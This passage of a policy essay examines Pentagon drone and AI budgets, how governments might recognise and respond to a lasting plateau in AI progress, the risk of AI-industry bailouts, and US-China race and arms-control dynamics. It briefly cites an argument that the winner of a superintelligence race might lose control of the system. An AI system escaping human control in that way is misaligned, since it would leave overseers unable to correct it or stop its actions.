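The DAWG request would mostly buy drones and the means to operate them. Hurst described the $53.6 billion as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack). The Pentagon wanted another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone weapons and related systems. Hurst said the combined total of more than $70 billion was "all going into existing systems and technologies", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

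The budget category obscures this, because the Pentagon requested the DAWG money as research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said the rules allow the Pentagon to buy equipment with such funds, though usually not large lots of a single item. Counting the $54.6 billion as AI research would give a figure more than ten times the $5.1 billion that the House proposed for DARPA's research in every field.

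Some of the money would pay for AI. DAWG tests software that lets one person direct many drones, and the Pentagon has chosen the company Shield AI to put its piloting software into a cheap attack drone. But these systems depend more on reliable navigation, communications and control than on the general reasoning of frontier models, so most of the case for them would still hold if those models stopped improving.

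### Which decisions cited technical evidence?

Officials cited the strongest evidence for the drones. Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where soldiers were using drones against other drones cheaply and on a large scale. This showed that such weapons could work in war, which no test of a missile defense has done, but left open whether the Pentagon could build them quickly and whether one office could manage $54.6 billion. Defense One noted that DAWG had too few contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to commit that much money in a year. It also noted that members of Congress doubted whether the rules on human control of weapons would work for thousands of drones at once.

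The budget request grew after Replicator's failures. Defense One interprets the new budget as a direct response to them, with more emphasis on software and more stable funding. That could be a sensible correction if the failures came from rushed buying and a lack of money. If the software for directing mixed groups of drones is not ready, a much bigger budget would repeat the mistake at greater expense. Releasing a smaller amount as the software passed agreed tests would show which explanation was right.

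The decisions about frontier AI rested on less technical evidence. Biden's order mentioned "recent advancements" in logistics, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and competitors racing to take the lead. Its statement of purpose cited no study of whether models would continue to improve as they grew larger. The order did address the shortage of electricity, one of the obstacles Reuters had reported, by directing officials toward sites near high-capacity power lines. The European Commission argued that gigafactories were needed to meet the computing needs of the largest models, but its announcement did not address whether still larger models would repay their cost.

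Security and competition were more prominent in all these explanations than any measurement of AI itself. Bego (2026) argues in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that such motives could keep AI spending high even as investors grow doubtful. In the two episodes so far, governments did not have to choose between those motives and the technical evidence, because models kept improving.

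## Would governments act on a lasting AI plateau?

The slowdown scares of 2024 and 2025 each passed within months, so nobody has seen how governments would respond to a lasting plateau. A plateau would probably reduce spending on larger models much more than spending on using existing ones. Officials would also probably see its effects in financial markets before they could be sure of it from test scores.

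### What would count as a plateau?

A workable definition needs measures of capability, a length of time and a condition on computing power. METR's measure, the length of programming task that a model completes half the time, doubled roughly every six months between GPT-3 and GPT-5. At that rate it grows 16-fold in two years. AI could count as having plateaued if three things happened over the same two years:

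- the task length less than doubled;
- scores on hard tests in several other subjects barely moved;
- the largest training runs used at least ten times as much computing power as before.

These thresholds are arbitrary, but a government that published them in advance would find it harder to move them later.

The condition on computing power separates a technical limit from a lack of money. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) describes both kinds of plateau: investors might stop paying for bigger models because profits don't arrive, or current methods might prove unsuited to important tasks.

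Companies might also slow down on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow progress, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that they "can slow down any time they want to." If they did, public test scores would flatten even though better models were still possible.

| Explanation | Early sign | What would later identify it |
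|---|---|---|
| The test is too easy | Scores level off near the top | Harder tests still show gains |
| Pause between methods | Larger models bring smaller gains | A new method restores progress |
| Shortage of money, chips or power | Few much larger models appear | Progress resumes when computing power grows |
| Deliberate slowdown | Companies release fewer new models | Their unreleased models are much better |
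| Lasting limit | Larger models bring smaller gains | Several companies stall for years despite more computing power and new methods |

A pause between methods and a lasting limit have the same early sign, and only time separates them. Suppose that one stall in ten is a lasting limit, and that any other stall has a 50 percent chance of ending in each six-month period. After a stall has continued for n such periods, the chance that it is a lasting limit is:

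0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5ⁿ)

That gives a probability that the plateau is lasting of 18 percent after six months, 31 percent after a year, 64 percent after two years and 88 percent after three. The starting numbers are invented, but on these assumptions a government that gave up after one year would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

Giving up too early could also be dangerous. Leicht expects any plateau to be temporary and points out that computing power would keep getting cheaper while it lasted. A new method could then advance very quickly, and people already used to AI would adopt it with little delay. By then, officials might have relaxed and stopped listening to experts whose earlier warnings seemed wrong. Leicht advises giving government offices the staff and access to follow the field themselves, which would be useful whether or not a plateau came.

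### How AI differs from a missile shield

| Question | Missile shield | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests it? | The sponsor, in a few staged flights | Paying users, every day |
| Who pays for it? | The government | Mostly private investors and customers |
| What is it worth if progress stops? | Perhaps little, if some warheads get through | About as much as before |
| How can a rival respond? | Add missiles or decoys | Copy it, or attack the systems that use it |

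A plateau in AI is harder to hide than a weakness in a missile defense because people use AI every day. A company will struggle to charge more for a new model that is no better than the old one, and the Pentagon can't keep customers' complaints secret by classifying them.

Ordinary customers don't test how AI performs in war, though. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, warns that pressure to deploy AI quickly could lead armed forces to skip tests. Its example is the V-22 transport plane, whose managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Software that controls weapons may therefore have more in common with missile defense than office software does.

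Private funding also limits a government's control over AI development. The same article cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and notes that most AI investment was private. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that spending has lagged well behind the announcement. Even a tenth of the planned amount would be ten times what the Pentagon spent on AI research and development in 2020. Congress can't end AI development by refusing to fund it, as it could with SDI, and if private investment collapsed, replacing it with public money would be very expensive.

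AI differs from missile defense most in what would remain useful if progress stopped. A leaky missile shield may be worth little, but a model that writes software will be about as useful next year as it is now, even if nobody builds a better one. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, makes a similar point about coding assistants and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some military uses would lose more of their value. For example, a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software gives less of an advantage once the enemy has one just as good.

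### Should adoption and training share a budget?

A plateau could strengthen the case for adopting AI, because agencies would no longer have reason to wait for a much better model next year. McNamara had a similar reason not to buy an interceptor that would soon be obsolete. The exceptions are projects that depend on abilities AI doesn't have yet. An agency that had bought thousands of drones, hoping software would soon coordinate them, would be unable to use them fully.

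Larger training runs are harder to defend because, even without a plateau, each further gain costs several times as much as the last. If the first gain costs $1 billion and each one after it costs ten times as much as the last, the third costs $100 billion. On a plateau, that $100 billion run would bring a smaller gain or none. The same money would pay for 100 experiments with new methods at $1 billion each, which would better preserve option value.

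Budgets rarely separate the training of new models from the use of existing ones, partly because the same data center can do both. Officials could defend a center built for training by saying that agencies will use it to run existing models. They might be right, but they should have to show that the agencies need that much computing power. Separate budget lines would let a legislature cut training without cutting adoption.

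### Investors would react first

AI companies and data center builders have borrowed and spent money expecting demand to keep growing. If models stopped improving, some of that demand might not appear. Share prices would fall, and builders would find it harder to refinance their loans. Some would then ask for government help, probably arguing that China would otherwise take the lead.

Markets can also fall while AI is improving quickly, so a selloff is poor evidence of a plateau. In October 2026 Meta's shares plunged after its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, turned negative. Fears about AI spending had already set off a global selloff in technology shares. Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, reports that Bessent denied that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy.

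The pressure on governments to act would depend on who holds the debt. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission signaled that it would exempt some data-center debt from important rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that this makes it easier to package risky debt and sell it throughout the financial system. If they are right, a crash would hurt many lenders outside the AI industry, and the government might rescue those lenders even if it was willing to let AI companies fail.

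### What have officials and companies said about a rescue?

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment in data centers. Many people took this as a request for a government guarantee, and Friar soon said she had worded it badly. White House adviser David Sacks promised "no federal bailout for AI," according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. But OpenAI had asked the government to make AI data centers eligible for manufacturing incentives. Unnamed officials repeated the administration's position in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

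In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House whether it planned to support AI companies with public money, and noted that OpenAI had been seeking wider tax incentives and loan guarantees. Warren's office (2026) later published her complaint that the company "appears to be privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay if its strategy failed.

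In 2026 the administration became interested in owning part of the AI industry. In June President Trump said of a public stake in AI companies, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for taking one in OpenAI, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. When Time magazine asked that fall about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Buying shares in a successful company is different from rescuing a failing one, but a government that owned shares would have another reason to prevent a crash, because it would lose money in one.

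Bessent took a harder line on legal responsibility, a separate question from whether the government would lend AI developers money. He said in September that the government would not give them a "liability shield" against the harm their systems might cause.

By November 2026, critics on the left and the right were warning of a government bailout of the AI industry. Horowitz (2026) compared the danger with the bank bailouts of 2008 and 2009 in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media. The Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026).

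Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think a rescue has already begun. They borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. In November the Senate passed a permitting bill that would speed up the building of data centers, and they count it as a covert bailout. Their use of the term seems too broad, because a government that expected AI to keep improving would also have reasons to want data centers built faster. The distinction is still useful, because an administration could keep its promise of "no federal bailout" while helping the industry in less visible ways.

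The denials are weak evidence of what the government would do in a crash, since no large AI developer needed rescuing when officials issued them. Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology companies are not "too big to fail" as banks were, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. A rescue may also be unnecessary for national security, because another American company could cheaply buy a bankrupt developer's data centers and models. The country might lose a skilled team, but the government could hire or fund that team for much less than the company's debts. A direct rescue of an AI developer therefore seems less likely than easier rules, more government contracts and help for lenders.

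### Is there a race to keep running?

Whether a government kept paying for larger models would depend partly on what it feared from its rival. American officials often describe AI as a race with China. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line. They also argue that leads are short because knowledge spreads. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Once competitors knew that the approach worked, they knew where to direct their efforts.

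Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. AI could become another exception if systems improved themselves quickly enough to keep extending a lead. They doubt this, because shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. But even a short lead can be valuable. Dodge and Hochberg point to an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026, and a hostile government could do a lot of damage with such a list in four months.

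*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* objects to the term "arms race" for another reason. Scholars usually reserve it for rivals whose military spending grows unusually fast, by more than 10 percent a year in one common definition, and military AI was far too small a part of defense budgets to qualify. That argument is weaker now, because the Pentagon's 2027 request for its autonomous warfare office was more than ten times the $5 billion it spent on AI research in 2020. Most of the request was for drones, however, and Congress offered much less.

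A plateau would strengthen the case against describing AI competition as a race. If the leader stopped improving, followers would catch up, and a country would gain little by spending more to stay ahead.

### Would fear of China outlast the plateau?

Dodge and Hochberg expect the rivalry to continue because it comes from a political conflict over how to organize the world, which a technical slowdown would not settle. They think China would sign an agreement and then cheat, and they recommend that the United States move as fast as possible while denying China advanced chips. Their argument is persuasive about rivalry in general but less so about a race to build larger models, because two hostile countries can drop a technology that no longer justifies the effort and compete over something else.

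But neither country could be sure that the other had stalled. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong, and Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. A plateau would prolong that period, because a stall in a rival's software would be even harder to confirm than the absence of Soviet missiles was.

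The rivalry could instead fade if the market declines. Mateusz suggests that a race that hit a plateau might end in another "AI winter," when funding collapses, or shift toward narrower, more profitable tools. Machine translation and Strategic Computing ended in roughly this way, but neither was nearly as prominent as AI is now.

Both forecasts could be partly right. Private spending on larger models would probably fall with the market, while governments kept paying for drones, cyber defense and the use of existing models. Fear of China could keep governments funding some training runs, though on a much smaller scale than the private runs they replaced.

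### Would a plateau make agreement easier?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that countries race toward superintelligence only because they expect it to give the winner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, racing is extremely dangerous, because a rival might attack before the project is finished, or the winner might lose control of the system. The paper therefore describes the race as a "trust dilemma," in which each country would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

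The table shows how this works, with invented scores for the United States. A higher score is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

With these scores, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that China will. A plateau would make it less harmful to hold back while China raced, because China would gain little. If the score for that outcome rose from 1 to 1.8, the required chance would fall to about 17 percent. But a plateau would also make a race between the two less dangerous, which would weaken the reason for an agreement. If the score for both racing also rose, from 2 to 2.5, the required chance would be about 41 percent, so an agreement would still need less trust than it would without a plateau.

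Experts disagree about whether either side could check the other's compliance. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading countries and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Dodge and Hochberg think that verification is almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

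A limit on very large training runs might be easier to check than a limit on AI, because such runs need huge data centers. It would also be easier to accept if neither country expected those runs to achieve much, as with missile defenses before the ABM Treaty. Like that treaty, such a limit would probably leave the two countries free to compete in other areas, such as drones and cyberattacks.

### What the United States and China have agreed

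At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, although AI progress had not plateaued. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

After a second summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had not explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater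 Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

By November 12 the U.S. and Chinese governments were developing the alert channel and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

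None of these announcements included a limit on spending or training. They followed weeks of public alarm about how powerful AI was becoming, which suggests that rapid progress can lead rivals to negotiate at least as well as a plateau could. If progress stopped, the alarm might fade before the talks produced anything binding. Shared testing methods could still help each country judge whether the other had also stalled.

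### Signs to watch

| Sign | What it might mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| METR's task length takes more than a year to double while training runs keep growing | Early evidence of a plateau | Very long tasks are hard to measure |
| Several companies postpone larger training runs but keep buying chips to run existing models | Developers expect little from greater scale | They may be short of power or slowing down on purpose |
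| Lenders charge much more for data-center debt | Investors are losing confidence | Builders may simply have built too much |
| Officials start to describe AI companies as essential to national security when discussing their debts | A rescue is becoming more likely | They may be seeking votes or campaign money |
| Budgets move money from training to adoption | The government is responding to evidence | Officials may have relabeled the same data centers |

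The best sign that a government was prepared to act would be an independent review that affected funding. Before paying for a large training run, a legislature could name the tests, the minimum improvement it expected and the evaluator. If the model fell short, the legislature would not release money for the next run until a smaller experiment gave better results. Golden Dome's prize contest already withholds payment from companies that miss a milestone, so the Pentagon knows how to write such conditions.

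The evaluator would need access to unreleased models, or it could mistake a deliberate slowdown for a technical limit. It should also report directly to Congress, so that doubts like those about Safeguard would not stay inside the executive branch.
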